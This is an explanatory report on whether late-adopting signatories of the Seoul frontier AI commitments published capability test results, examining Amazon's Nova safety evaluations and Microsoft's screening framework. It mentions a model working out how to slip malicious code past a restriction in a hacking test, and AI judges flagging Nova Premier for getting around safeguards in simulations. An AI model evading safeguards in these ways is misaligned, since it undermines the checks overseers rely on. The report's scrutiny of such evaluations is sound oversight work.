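# Whether published frontier safety frameworks led late-adopting AI developers to report capability tests

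## What the companies promised in Seoul and what would count as keeping the promise

A frontier safety framework is a document in which an AI developer states which severe risks it tests its models for, how dangerous a model would have to be before extra safeguards apply, and what the company does when a model reaches that point. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023. OpenAI followed in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024, according to *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024). That same month, at the AI Seoul Summit, sixteen companies signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the Seoul commitments). Each promised to publish a framework, to assess its most advanced models against the limits in it, and to be open about how it did so.

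Among the signatories, only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had a framework before the commitments. The other signatories, the late adopters, therefore offer a way to test whether a framework changes what a developer tells the public. If it does, the change should appear in the documents they issued with their later models.

### Tests, thresholds, frameworks and model cards

A capability test, or dangerous capability evaluation, measures whether a model could help cause severe harm, for example with biological weapons or cyberattacks. The cheapest kind is an exam. Biologists write questions about handling pathogens, and testers compare the model's answers with experts' answers. Other tests set the model a practical task, such as breaking into a deliberately vulnerable computer. In an uplift study, one group of people attempts a harmful task, or a harmless stand-in for it, with the model's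 help, another group attempts it without, and the testers compare how far each group got. Developers often combine these methods. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of frameworks by a research organisation that tests AI models, gives the example of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic ran uplift trials with novices, tested how much of the work of acquiring a pathogen the model could automate, and scored the model on LAB-Bench, a public set of biology questions.

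Most of the numbers companies publish with a model are not results of capability tests in this sense. Mathematics and coding scores measure a model's general ability. Refusal rates measure how often the model declines harmful requests, but not what it could do for someone who got around that safeguard.

A threshold is the level of capability or risk at which a framework requires safeguards or forbids release. Most companies define theirs in words. G42, a company in Abu Dhabi, sets one of its thresholds at a model that enables "an individual with only introductory biology experience" to develop a biological weapon. METR points out that xAI and the coding company Magic rely more on benchmark scores. When a threshold is defined in words, someone at the company has to judge from the test results whether the model has reached it. A company makes a threshold finding when it publishes that judgement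 about a named model.

The framework covers a company's frontier models in general. Amazon's, for instance, begins by citing the Seoul commitments and then sets out the protocols the company will follow so that its frontier models do not expose critical capabilities. A model card is the document that a developer issues with one particular model, describing its abilities, limits and tests; developers often call the longer ones system cards or safety reports. Readers can learn from the framework what Amazon would do about a dangerous model, but they need the card to learn whether a given model is dangerous.

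### What the signatories agreed to

The UK government published *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) on 21 May 2024. AGORA (2024), an archive of AI policy documents, reproduces the full text and lists the first sixteen signatories. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI already had frameworks. The other thirteen were Amazon, Cohere, G42, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai. On 7 February 2025 the UK government added four names, which MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, reported as Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI. That makes twenty signatories, seventeen of them late adopters.

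The signatories had until "the upcoming AI Summit in France" to publish, and that summit opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) gives that date as the deadline. The four newcomers joined three days before the deadline, though Magic had already had a framework since July 2024.

The commitments have a preamble and eight numbered paragraphs, and only part of the text concerns reporting. In paragraph I the companies promise to assess the risks of their frontier models at every stage, "including before deploying that model or system". The assessment should cover the model's capabilities, the context in which it is developed and used, and how well the safeguards work. It should also consider results from internal and external evaluations "as appropriate", which leaves the choice of tests largely to the company.

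In Paragraph II, the companies promise to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and to assess whether a model has breached them, including how close it has come. According to a note at the end of the text, it should be possible to assess whether a breach has happened, so a threshold too vague to apply would fall short. The same note allows companies to define thresholds by capability, estimated risk, safeguards or deployment setting. A company that defines its threshold by the risk remaining after safeguards could therefore correctly report that a very capable model is below its threshold.

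In paragraph VII, the companies promise public transparency on how they implement the first six paragraphs, except where publication would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree "disproportionate to the societal benefit". Companies should still share what they withhold with trusted actors such as their home governments, as appropriate. In the preamble, the signatories also affirm a list of current best practices, including reporting publicly on their models' capabilities and limitations and on appropriate and inappropriate uses.

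The commitments do not plainly require companies to publish capability test results for each new model, and the term "model card" appears nowhere in them. Paragraph VII still seems to call for some public account of the results, because implementing paragraphs I and II means assessing particular models against particular thresholds, and a framework written before a model exists can't show that anyone did so. A company could instead point to the preamble, where the signatories undertake to demonstrate what they have achieved "by publishing a safety framework", and conclude that the framework itself is the public proof. That reading fits paragraph VII less well, but a company that adopted it would not be obviously in breach. The commitments require assessment before deployment but set no date for reporting the results to the public.

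The commitments are also limited to frontier AI, which the signatories define as general-purpose AI that is highly capable, can handle many different kinds of task and can "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". Taken literally, this definition covers a handful of models at any one time, and the threshold rises whenever a leading developer releases something better. Nobody is responsible for deciding which models qualify. A signatory a year behind the leaders can argue that it owes no assessment at all, and several of the late adopters are smaller developers that could at least make that argument.

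### Who published a framework, and when

METR's running list of published frameworks, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, had eleven entries soon after the Paris summit. By late March 2025 NVIDIA had published a framework too, and METR counted twelve in the first edition of its comparison to cover the late adopters. The list still had twelve companies in December 2025, nine of them late adopters.

The dates for those nine come from several sources. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* gives Magic's, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) dates Naver's to 2024. A copy of METR's list on the Longterm Wiki, titled *METR's Analysis of Frontier AI Safety Cases (FAISC)*, gives exact days for Meta and Microsoft. For Cohere, Amazon and xAI's draft, the best evidence is each document's file name. METR seems to list frameworks in order of publication, and it lists G42 and Cohere between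 Meta and Microsoft, which would put G42 and Cohere in the first week of February or just after it. The table follows METR's December 2025 edition for risk areas and for whether each framework has thresholds. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

| Company | First framework | Risk areas | Thresholds, according to METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magic | July 2024 | Cyberattacks, automated AI research, autonomous replication, biological weapons | Yes |
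| Naver | 2024 | Loss of control; misuse, e.g. biochemical weapons | No |
| Meta | 3 February 2025 | Cybersecurity, chemical and biological risks | Yes |
| G42 | Probably 3–8 February 2025 | Biological threats, cyberattacks | Yes |
| Cohere | February 2025, probably by the 8th | Malicious use (malware, child sexual exploitation); harmful outputs (discrimination, insecure code) | No |
| Microsoft | 8 February 2025 | CBRN, cyberattacks, advanced autonomy | Yes |
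| Amazon | Probably 9 February 2025 | CBRN, cyberattacks, automated AI research | Yes |
| xAI | Draft, 20 February 2025 | Malicious use, including CBRN and cyber weapons; loss of control | Yes |
| NVIDIA | By late March 2025 | Cyberattacks, CBRN, persuasion and manipulation, large-scale discrimination | No |

If the probable dates are right, seven late adopters met the deadline, and five of them published in the week before the summit. That cluster is hard to explain without the deadline. xAI published only a draft, ten days late. Its final version came on 20 August 2025, according to *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025), part of a grading of AI companies by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group.

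Eight signatories, all late adopters, are missing from the table. In December 2025 METR listed six of them as having published no frontier safety framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The other two were IBM, which had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung, which had published a safety framework for AI that runs on its devices. METR counts neither among the twelve. This explains why totals in the literature differ. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight signatories that broke the promise, while *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) names the six without IBM and Samsung. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) disagrees with METR and Stelling and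 colleagues about Zhipu, now called Z.ai, and records a published framework there.

As the last column of the table shows, METR found no capability thresholds in the frameworks that Cohere, Naver and NVIDIA published, although paragraph II is entirely about setting them. However thoroughly these three companies test, they have no thresholds of their own against which to report the results.

Companies also revise their frameworks, so a fair assessment compares each model with the version in force on the day of its release. Meta issued version 1.1 in July 2025, and Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) lists Meta and xAI among five companies that published and updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union approached.

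### A scale for comparing the reports

The commitments contain no measure of how well a company reports. To compare companies that publish very different documents, it helps to give each model a reporting level from 0 to 3:

- Level 0: the company reports no capability tests.
- Level 1: the company reports capability tests but does not connect them to its framework.
- Level 2: the company gives results in the risk areas of its framework, and presents them as such, by naming the framework or using its categories.
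- Level 3: the company gives those results together with a threshold finding.

Some cases need rules set in advance. If a company declares that its model stays below every threshold but publishes no results, the model gets level 1, because the public learns only that some testing took place. If a company reports on only some of its framework's risk areas, the model gets the level it earned in those areas, with a note of the missing areas. A signatory with no framework can't score above level 1, and a company whose framework has no thresholds can't score above level 2.

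Two yes-or-no checks accompany the level. The first is whether the company published the report by the day of release. Paragraph VII doesn't require this, so a late report doesn't breach the text, but it is of little use to people who start using the model before the report appears. The second is whether the company reported again, at the same level or higher, for its next major model, since one good card may reflect a single energetic team or a launch that happened to fall close to a summit. Stelling and colleagues left model cards out of their own assessment partly because the cards vary in depth even between models from the same company.

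An imaginary developer, Larkfield, illustrates how the scale works. Its framework has two risk areas. A model crosses the biological threshold if it gives a novice significant help in making a known pathogen, and the cyber threshold if it can break into a well-defended company network unaided. In March, Larkfield releases a model named Heron, with a card.

Suppose the card contains scores in mathematics, coding and translation, plus a table showing that Heron refuses 98% of requests for weapons advice. The card would be level 0 because none of these results measure Heron's capabilities involving pathogens or networks.

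If the card also reported that outside testers gave Heron forty hacking exercises and Heron solved nine, the card would move up to level 1. It would then include a real capability test with a result, but Larkfield wouldn't have mentioned its framework, and readers couldn't tell how nine out of forty relates to the company's cyber threshold.

Now suppose Larkfield puts the hacking result in a section on its framework and adds a biological one, in which Heron answered 58% of a set of virology questions correctly and the virologists who sat the same exam averaged 46%. This is level 2. Readers have figures for both risk areas, and one is worrying, but Larkfield hasn't said whether it thinks beating virologists in an exam amounts to significant help for a novice.

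To qualify for level 3, Larkfield has to state a conclusion about whether Heron reaches the thresholds. It writes that Heron falls short of the biological threshold because novices with access to Heron completed no more steps of a stand-in laboratory task than novices with a search engine, and that Heron falls short of the cyber threshold because it solved none of the hardest exercises. Outsiders can now dispute this reasoning, for example by objecting that the laboratory task was too easy or that the novices had only an afternoon. Larkfield would also have qualified for level 3 if it had concluded that Heron does reach a threshold.

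The card came out on release day, so Heron passes the timing check. In October Larkfield releases Heron 2 with a card that reports only coding scores. Heron 2 is at level 0, and Larkfield fails the repetition check.

### What a reporting level cannot show

Level 0 means that the public heard nothing, though the company may still have run tests. Stelling and colleagues make this point about frameworks, where a company with strong internal practice but little documentation can look worse than one with weak practice and fuller documents. The same applies to model cards. Paragraph VII also allows a company to withhold details from the public and pass them to its government. Conversely, a company can promise in its framework to share results and then release a model without a card, as Stelling and colleagues say xAI did with Grok 4. They argue that without independent audits, outsiders can't tell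 a careful company that publishes little from a careless one with well-written documents.

A high level doesn't prove that the testing was good either. A company may set its threshold so high that a dangerous model would fall below it, which is one of the quality gaps that Stelling and colleagues say their method cannot detect. The test may also be too weak. A model will score lower than it would in the hands of a determined user if it gets little time, no tools and no second attempt, or if its safeguards make it refuse the test questions. Testers use the word "elicitation" for getting a model to show everything it can do. In its December 2025 comparison, METR found that seven of the twelve frameworks state an intention to do this. The late adopters among the seven are Meta, G42, Microsoft and Amazon. A threshold finding from xAI or Magic would rest on a framework that states no such intention.

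The scale also ignores how thorough the testing was. A card with two thin tests and a confident threshold finding gets level 3, while a card that reports a large, careful uplift study but doesn't mention the framework gets level 1. This ordering suits the question of whether frameworks shaped the reporting, which depends on the link between test and framework. It would be misleading as a ranking of safety work, so the level has to appear with the number of tests, their difficulty and who ran them.

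## Amazon and the Nova models

Amazon launched its first Nova models in December 2024, two months before it had a framework. Amazon (2024) described them in a technical report that was also the model card. Some work on weapons risks had begun by then. When Amazon (2025) documented the next model, Nova Premier, it referred back to the December report for its three kinds of red-teaming, in which the company's own staff, automated attacks and outside firms try to make a model misbehave. It also referred back to an earlier testing method, which it had since extended with an outside partner, the Gomes Group, to cover weaknesses involving chemical synonyms. Some of Amazon's testing therefore predated its framework, but the company had no thresholds in December 2024, so it could not report whether the models had reached one.

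### The thresholds and the promises attached to them

Amazon published its Frontier Model Safety Framework in February 2025. It has one threshold for each of its three risk areas.

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons: a model crosses the threshold if it gives "expert-level, interactive instruction" that would let a non-expert "reliably produce and deploy a CBRN weapon". The help has to go materially beyond what public research and tools such as internet search already offer.
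- Offensive cyber operations: a model crosses the threshold if it would let "a moderately skilled actor" find new, high-value vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation. Amazon's example of such a person is someone with an undergraduate's understanding of hacking. Again, the help has to exceed that of public tools.
- Automated AI research and development: a model crosses the threshold if it can replace human researchers and fully automate the making of frontier models that pose a severe risk, for example by speeding up work on CBRN weapons.

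These thresholds are high. A model that got a novice most of the way to making a pathogen, but not reliably, would fall below the first, and one that did nine-tenths of an AI laboratory's research would fall below the third.

Amazon promises not to release a model that reaches a capability threshold until it has put appropriate safeguards in place. It commits to running a "maximal capability evaluation" to establish the outer limit of what the model can do, then a "safeguards evaluation" to check whether the safeguards work. It lists benchmarks, expert red-teaming and uplift studies as its methods, and defines an uplift study as a controlled trial. Amazon also promises to publish information about the safety evaluation "in connection with the launch" of each frontier model, but doesn't say that this information will include results.

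### What buyers of Nova Premier could read on release day

Nova Premier, then Amazon's most capable model, came out on 30 April 2025 with a short technical report and model card. Amazon gave each of the three risk areas a paragraph, in which it named the benchmarks, mentioned red-teaming and uplift studies, and concluded that the model stayed below the threshold. It gave no scores from these tests, such as how many hacking challenges the model solved, although it did report that Nova Premier resolved 42.4% of the software problems in SWE-bench Verified, a standard coding benchmark.

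The red-teaming section was similar. Nemesys Insights, a specialist firm, had worked through scenarios such as an insider sabotaging a nuclear plant and the theft of plutonium, and the consultancy Deloitte had tested scientific knowledge relevant to biological weapons. Amazon didn't report what either firm found.

Seven members of Amazon's responsible AI team published the results of the evaluation in July 2025, at least two months after the launch. Their paper, *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi et al., 2025), declared the model safe for public release in all three areas.

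### Biology and chemistry

The paper reports scores on four benchmarks. The table lists them alongside scores for a later model, Nova 2 Lite, which come from *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework*, a second paper by Krishna, Memelli and colleagues (2026). The virology and Cybench figures for all three models come from that second paper, so they became public only in January 2026.

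| Benchmark | Task | Nova Pro (2024) | Nova Premier | Nova 2 Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio | 1,273 multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology | 82% | 84% | 82% |
| WMDP-Chem | 408 multiple-choice questions on hazardous chemistry | 63% | 66% | 71% |
| ProtocolQA | Find the fix for an error planted in a laboratory procedure, 108 questions | 34% | 48% | 49% |
| BioLP-bench | Find mistakes in laboratory protocols, in free text | 10% | 23% | 24% |
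| Virology Capabilities Test | Troubleshoot difficult virology procedures | 15% | 30% | 29% |
| Cybench, unaided | 40 hacking challenges | 2.5% | 2.5% | 10% |
| Cybench, with guidance | The same 40 challenges | 7.5% | 7.5% | 15% |

Factual knowledge scores barely changed between Nova Pro and Nova Premier, but the score on BioLP-bench, which covers practical laboratory work, more than doubled. Krishna and colleagues find it reassuring that Premier's knowledge scores lie in the normal range for frontier models, but they put that range at 40 to 90%, and almost any competent model would fall inside it. They also give no human scores for comparison.

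For the expert part of the test, Nemesys staff wrote or chose 120 prompts, half on synthetic biology and half on microbiology and delivery systems, each meant to indicate whether the model could give real help. Three experts then "blind-scored" every answer, which probably means that they saw neither the others' grades nor the model's identity. Nova Premier refused 17% of the prompts, partly deflected another 18% and answered the remaining 78 directly. Of those 78, the experts had marked 44 as questions the model should definitely not answer. The reported failure rate is 61%, which implies that about 72 prompts carried that mark. The direct answers averaged 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy and 6.6 for completeness. On a third scale, where higher means more dangerous, they averaged 4.2.

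Nemesys concluded that Nova Premier routinely displayed a capability "necessary but not sufficient" to cross the threshold for biological threats. This conclusion was more worrying than anything in the April model card, where Amazon had said only that the model stayed below the threshold and posed no elevated security risk.

This somewhat supports the finding. The answers were accurate but incomplete, and a novice who needs complete instructions can't do much with two-thirds of them. But the published study included no novices. Experts graded text, and the paper contains no trial comparing people with and without the model, although its abstract lists "uplift studies" among the methods and Amazon's own framework defines the term as that kind of trial. Nemesys itself called the analysis limited and exploratory. The 120 prompts covered only biology. The paper reports a multiple-choice exam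 for chemical weapons and no separate result for radiological or nuclear weapons.

The virology scores make the gap look larger. Nova Premier scored 30% on the Virology Capabilities Test, while expert virologists with internet access average 22.1%, according to Krishna and colleagues. The test came out in the same month as the model, so it is unsurprising that the launch tests didn't include it, but readers of the July paper judged the biological finding without knowing that the model outscored specialists at troubleshooting laboratory work. The score makes "necessary but not sufficient" less reassuring, because practical troubleshooting is one of the things a novice would lack, though it doesn't mean that a novice could build a weapon.

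### Hacking

Amazon used two sets of automated tests for cyber capabilities. Nova Premier clearly improved over Nova Pro on the first, a collection of question sets on security knowledge. The second was Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag challenges in which the model has to break into a small program or server and retrieve a hidden string of text. The two models did equally well on Cybench, and Krishna and colleagues infer that Nova Premier's greater security knowledge hadn't made it better at carrying out attacks.

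Krishna and colleagues showed the Cybench result only as a chart. The figures in the other paper's table, published six months later, would mean that Nova Premier solved one of 40 challenges unaided and three with guidance. The chart's axis runs to 20% in the copy that Krishna and colleagues posted on Amazon's site. That is an odd scale for bars of 2.5% and 7.5%, so the two papers may have scored the challenges differently.

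The bigger problem is that the model's low score may mostly reflect its safeguards. In one challenge, it worked out how to get malicious code past a restriction, but Amazon's content filter stopped it before it could write the final step. In several cryptographic puzzles, it described the right attack but didn't finish it, which the authors attribute to safety training "rather than a gap in technical knowledge". Amazon's framework calls for measuring the outer limit of the model's capability before testing the safeguards, and a run with the filters on can't measure that limit. The authors also counted only challenges solved in a single response, while a real attacker would try again.

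Amazon's own security teams did the expert red-teaming. On one track, they worked with the model step by step to write malware that security software wouldn't detect. On the other, they gave it old versions of open-source programs, containing flaws that developers later fixed, and checked whether it could find those flaws by itself. Amazon reported that the model has "capable guardrails" because it deflected requests or triggered filters when the conversation turned to advanced evasion. Amazon published no counts of attempts or successes, and no result for the second track, which was closest to its threshold because that threshold is about finding new vulnerabilities. No outside reviewer looked at this area.

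Nova Premier was probably below the cyber threshold, because a model that solves so few public exercises is unlikely to enable an undergraduate to find and exploit valuable new security flaws. But that conclusion is based more on the model's general weakness than on the tests Amazon designed to assess the threshold.

### Automated AI research

The finding here is much easier to accept. Krishna and colleagues ran Nova Premier on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning engineering problems in which a model works alone with a fixed computing budget. They describe three of the problems in detail but give no overall score. In the first, Nova Premier had to repair a deliberately damaged part of a language model. It worked out the damaged model's dimensions from error messages, then submitted a file that crashed. In the second, it had to make a training script run faster without changing the result,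 and it found plausible speed-ups but struggled with the configuration. In the third, it rebuilt a small language model using only a short list of permitted operations, and got it working at roughly the level it had started from.

Amazon also ran 100 simulated projects in which several copies of the model cooperated or competed, while other AI models watched for unsafe behaviour such as getting around a safeguard. These judges flagged Nova Premier in 56% of the projects and the older Nova Pro in 33%. Amazon attributes the rise to the newer model's ability to handle more complex interactions, and writes that on review none of the flagged behaviour crossed a threshold. It's good that Amazon published a result in which its newer model was flagged more often, but outsiders can't check the explanation without examples of the flagged behaviour.

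METR read the full transcripts of six RE-Bench tasks and the simulation logs. According to Amazon's summary, METR rescored the submissions, found each one broken or clearly worse than the reference solution, and agreed that the model was below the threshold. It also noticed that filters were active during the simulations and recommended repeating some simulations without them, to rule out the possibility that the model was more capable than it appeared. Amazon describes METR and Nemesys as "independent auditors", but METR had given Amazon feedback on the framework while the company was drafting it.

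The threshold requires full automation of frontier research. A model that can't reliably finish a single engineering task is far from meeting it, and better testing would hardly have changed that.

### Nova 2: one model with results and two without

Amazon announced the second generation at the end of 2025, and AWS's *Nova 2 Lite* page gives 2 December as that model's launch date. The family's technical report covers Lite, the more capable Pro, a model called Omni that also handles sound and produces images, and the speech model Sonic. Amazon repeats the April pattern almost word for word in the report. It gives each risk area a paragraph, names the tests and concludes that the models stay below the threshold, but reports no scores. The framework section covers Lite, Pro and Omni but not Sonic.

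Amazon now begins its conclusion on CBRN weapons with "While we continue our assessments." This could mean only that Amazon keeps testing after a launch, as it should, but it could also mean that Nova 2 went on sale before Nemesys had finished, although Amazon's framework promises evaluation before deployment.

The full results for Nova 2 Lite came out on 27 January 2026, eight weeks after the launch. Krishna and colleagues kept the structure of the Premier paper and strengthened parts of it by adding the virology test, a set of questions about pictures of 105 chemicals, and actual figures for Cybench. They dropped the multi-agent simulations, the measure on which Premier had looked worse than its predecessor.

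The most important addition is a study by Nemesys with nearly 800 participants. Nemesys concluded that the model stayed below the overall CBRN threshold but also found "a meaningful performance uplift in the radiological domain", where people with the model did better on the scientific and technical parts of planning an attack. Amazon responded with stronger filters and more monitoring on those topics.

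This is the clearest case of the framework working as Amazon had described it. An outside firm tested people and found uplift, and Amazon changed its safeguards and published the fact. But the published account is only one paragraph long. Amazon doesn't give the size of the uplift, the participants' background, the task, the number of people in each group or whether the filters were on. It calls the work an uplift study in one sentence and a red-teaming exercise in the next. It says the model is below the threshold for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, but for radiological weapons it relies on the "overall" result, even though its threshold refers to "a CBRN weapon" and doesn't provide for averaging across the four kinds. The study is also undated, so it isn't clear whether customers were already using the model when Amazon added the filters.

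Nova 2 Lite solved four of the forty Cybench challenges unaided and six with guidance, while its predecessors had solved one and three, respectively. The paper calls this a 7.5% improvement, but the increase is 7.5 percentage points, and the number solved unaided quadrupled. Although the scores are still low, the trend matters for the next model, and the 7.5% figure obscures it.

Some of the paper's interpretation is also generous. In one reverse-engineering task, the model gave a size as 4 bytes when the right answer was 8, and the paper says this "avoided" the final step of the attack. That was a mistake in arithmetic or reading, not caution, and a slightly better model won't make it.

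Amazon's testers also connected the model to Hack The Box, a training platform with simulated company networks, and let it work first alone, then with added background information, then alongside a person. They found marginal improvement in cloud security, "within 10% of human baseline", and judged the model below the threshold. They don't say how many people or machines were involved, and they describe setting up separate malware tests but report no results from them. The framework's threshold concerns help for a moderately skilled person, but the introduction to the paper's cyber section changes this to "a non-expert", and a model has to be considerably better to turn a non-expert into a competent hacker. Their conclusion returns to the framework's wording.

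For AI research, the evidence is again a description of three RE-Bench tasks, which the model either failed or struggled through. This time there is also a statement in METR's own words. METR believes that Nova 2 Lite doesn't cross Amazon's threshold for AI research, based primarily on transcripts and benchmark scores that Amazon supplied. Amazon also gave METR information to help rule out that the tests had greatly understated the model's abilities. METR reviewed Amazon's tests but ran none of its own. Amazon claims more broadly that external reviewers agree the model is safe for public release, but METR's statement covers only one of Amazon's three thresholds.

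Amazon does not appear to have published such a paper for Nova 2 Pro or Nova 2 Omni. The gap matters for Pro because Amazon presented it as the most intelligent model in the family and wrote that it had tested Pro in detail, with outside assessors. Pro completed 41.3% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench, which measures work at a computer's command line, compared with 32.5% for Lite and 11.3% for Premier. Command-line skill is relevant to both hacking and AI research, yet Amazon has given the public only a one-line assurance about Pro, despite publishing detailed results for the weaker Lite.

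Amazon has a partial excuse, since only Lite was generally available at launch, while Pro and Omni were previews, according to systems-analysis.ru's wiki-style page *Nova (Amazon)*. In the Lite paper, Krishna and colleagues promise safety reports on other Nova models "as they are made generally available". If Pro and Omni never left preview, that promise did not yet require reports on them. However, the framework ties publication to a model's launch, and a preview already gives some customers access to the model. Krishna and colleagues also extend the Lite results to Nova Act, a product that operates websites for its users and runs on a customised version of Lite, but they offer no separate tests of that version.

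### What Amazon told the OECD

Between the two papers, on 31 October 2025, Amazon filed its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) under a voluntary G7 scheme in which AI developers answer a standard questionnaire that the OECD publishes. Amazon says in the report that it assesses its Nova models against the thresholds before deployment, and it repeatedly cites the Nova Premier paper as its example.

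The submission describes Amazon's methods fairly accurately, but it is more favorable than the record on two points. First, it calls the work of Nemesys and METR "independent verification" without mentioning Nemesys's phrase "necessary but not sufficient" or METR's advice to repeat tests without filters. Second, in response to a question about how often such reports are updated and how they reflect major new releases, Amazon says it publishes detailed documentation, with technical reports and model cards updated for each release. Five weeks later, this held for Nova 2 only in that a model card appeared. The submission contains no capability scores of its own and does not commit Amazon to publishing results by the day of release.

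The OECD's catalogue entry *Amazon Nova Premier* repeats the finding that the model was below the CBRN threshold. The entry carries a disclaimer that the OECD hasn't vetted the content, so it shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

### 2026: a retreat and an open-weight model

In June 2026 Amazon's head of AI, Peter DeSantis, conceded that the company's models "haven't been at the frontier", as Stan (2026) reported in *Amazon AI chief admits models lag OpenAI and Anthropic*. This makes the below-threshold findings more believable, since a model that trails the leaders is less likely to be the first to cross a threshold. The Seoul commitments define frontier AI so narrowly that they may not have applied to Nova at all, but Amazon never claimed that exemption. It called Nova Premier "frontier-scale" and tested it accordingly, which is more than a strict reading of the commitments would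 have required.

A month later, Business Insider reported that Amazon was winding down most of the Nova line. The Spokesman-Review's *Amazon winds down most flagship AI models in strategy overhaul* relays that report and lists Premier and Omni among the affected models. Existing customers can still use them, but Amazon will not develop them further, according to The Decoder's *Amazon reportedly scales back its Nova AI models*. Both outlets expected a new flagship at Amazon's autumn conference.

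Amazon's cloud division unveiled Ergo, an open-weight model, on 2 December 2026 (Moore, 2026, *AWS unveils Ergo, its US-made, open-weight AI model*). Anyone can download the model and run it on their own computers. Amazon addressed Nova 2 Lite's radiological uplift with filters and monitoring on its own servers, which do not protect copies that run elsewhere. A finding on whether Ergo crosses a threshold would therefore have to be based on what the model can do with its safeguards removed, and Amazon's published tests of Nova were weakest on this point.

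### Reporting levels

Nova Premier and Nova 2 Lite both rose from 1 to 3 when their papers appeared, on a scale from 0 (no capability tests) to 3 (results with a threshold finding). They started at 1 because their launch documents gave threshold findings without results.

| Model | Launch | Level on launch day | Level after later publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Nova models | December 2024 | At most 1 | No change |
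| Nova Premier | 30 April 2025 | 1 | 3 (July 2025) |
| Nova 2 Lite | 2 December 2025 | 1 | 3 (27 January 2026) |
| Nova 2 Pro | December 2025, preview | 1 | No change |
| Nova 2 Omni | December 2025, preview | 1 | No change |
| Ergo | 2 December 2026 | Not rated | Not rated |

The first models may not qualify even for level 1, depending on how much of the early red-teaming measured knowledge and how much measured only refusals. Ergo has no rating because news of a launch is not enough to base one on. Amazon passes the repetition check with Nova 2 Lite but fails the timing check at level 3 both times, first by at least two months and then by eight weeks.

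## Microsoft and the MAI models

Microsoft traces its framework to the Seoul commitments. Under the framework, the company first screens a model with general benchmarks, and tests it for dangerous capabilities only if the scores put it at the frontier. A model that scores below the frontier can therefore be released without any dangerous-capability tests. Amazon, by contrast, ran weapons and hacking tests on models that trailed the leaders. In August 2025 Microsoft's AI division, Microsoft AI, began releasing its own models under the name MAI, and the documents issued with them show how much of this procedure outsiders can see.

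### Screening first, testing second

The first version of Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) covers three dangerous capabilities: help with CBRN weapons, offensive cyber operations, and advanced autonomy, which includes AI research. In the first stage, the "leading indicator assessment", Microsoft tests for these only indirectly, by running benchmarks of six general abilities: general reasoning, science and mathematics, reasoning over long texts, spatial understanding, autonomy with planning and tool use, and software engineering. It uses a benchmark only if the best models typically score under 70%, because a benchmark that every model passes can't identify the leaders. The assumption behind this stage is that a model able to help design a pathogen would also stand out in general reasoning or science.

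A model that shows "frontier capabilities" goes on to the second stage, the deeper capability assessment. According to a footnote in the 2025 version, a model qualifies if it makes a significant jump beyond the existing frontier in one of the six abilities, or beats frontier performance in most of them. At this stage, Microsoft tests for the dangerous capabilities themselves, trying to draw out everything the model can do, for example by training it further on the task or connecting it to tools. It also considers how much the model adds to what people can already get elsewhere.

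Each capability receives a rating of low, medium, high or critical. Microsoft can release a model rated low or medium if it has appropriate safeguards. If the rating is high or critical, Microsoft must add safeguards until a second assessment gives a rating of medium or low.

An appendix to the February 2026 revision of Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* defines the ratings in words. For CBRN weapons, a model rates medium if it gives an expert some help with a known threat, and high if it gives someone with a general science education meaningful help in developing and delivering one. The autonomy scale is based on how long tasks take a person. A model rates low if it completes a few basic tasks of under an hour, medium if it handles a few hours' work, and high if it can do several days' work and recover from complex errors. Only a model that fully automates AI research rates critical.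 Amazon's single threshold for AI research is at about the critical level, so Microsoft would flag a model much earlier, provided the model reaches the stage where it is rated.

A model qualifies for Microsoft's low rating for CBRN weapons if it "does not respond" to queries about such attacks. A model that could help but refuses would fit that description, even though Microsoft says it assigns the rating before taking safeguards into account.

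### How a model can leave nothing to report

Suppose Microsoft trains a model called Finch and screens it under the 2025 rules, with these invented scores:

| General ability | Best existing model | Finch |
|---|---|---|
| General reasoning | 62% | 60% |
| Science and mathematics | 58% | 61% |
| Long texts | 66% | 59% |
| Spatial understanding | 49% | 44% |
| Autonomy and tool use | 55% | 52% |
| Software engineering | 57% | 59% |

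Finch leads in two of six abilities, by three points and two points. These leads are too few for a majority and probably too small for a significant jump, so the assessment stops. Microsoft checks that Finch refuses harmful requests, then releases it. Nobody has tested whether Finch can troubleshoot a virology procedure or break into a server, and it has no risk rating because ratings come from the deeper assessment. Its card can truthfully report mathematics, coding and refusal scores, and the card would be at reporting level 0.

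Microsoft would have followed its procedure correctly, and Finch may be harmless. But the screening compares Finch with other models, while the ratings describe how much a model could help an attacker. If the best existing models would already rate high for CBRN weapons, Finch probably would too, and it would still pass the screening because it is no better than they are.

Microsoft can reasonably argue that a model adds little danger if people can already get equally capable ones, and the framework does take this into account. The argument works well if those other models are open-weight and anyone can download them, but less well if they have strict filters and monitoring. Finch might then be easier to misuse, and Microsoft would have no rating to help it decide how strong its safeguards should be.

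### What changed in February 2026

Microsoft revised the framework after a year. Its change log cites the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and new laws in California and New York. In the table, a FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, and the total number of FLOPs measures how much computing was used to train a model.

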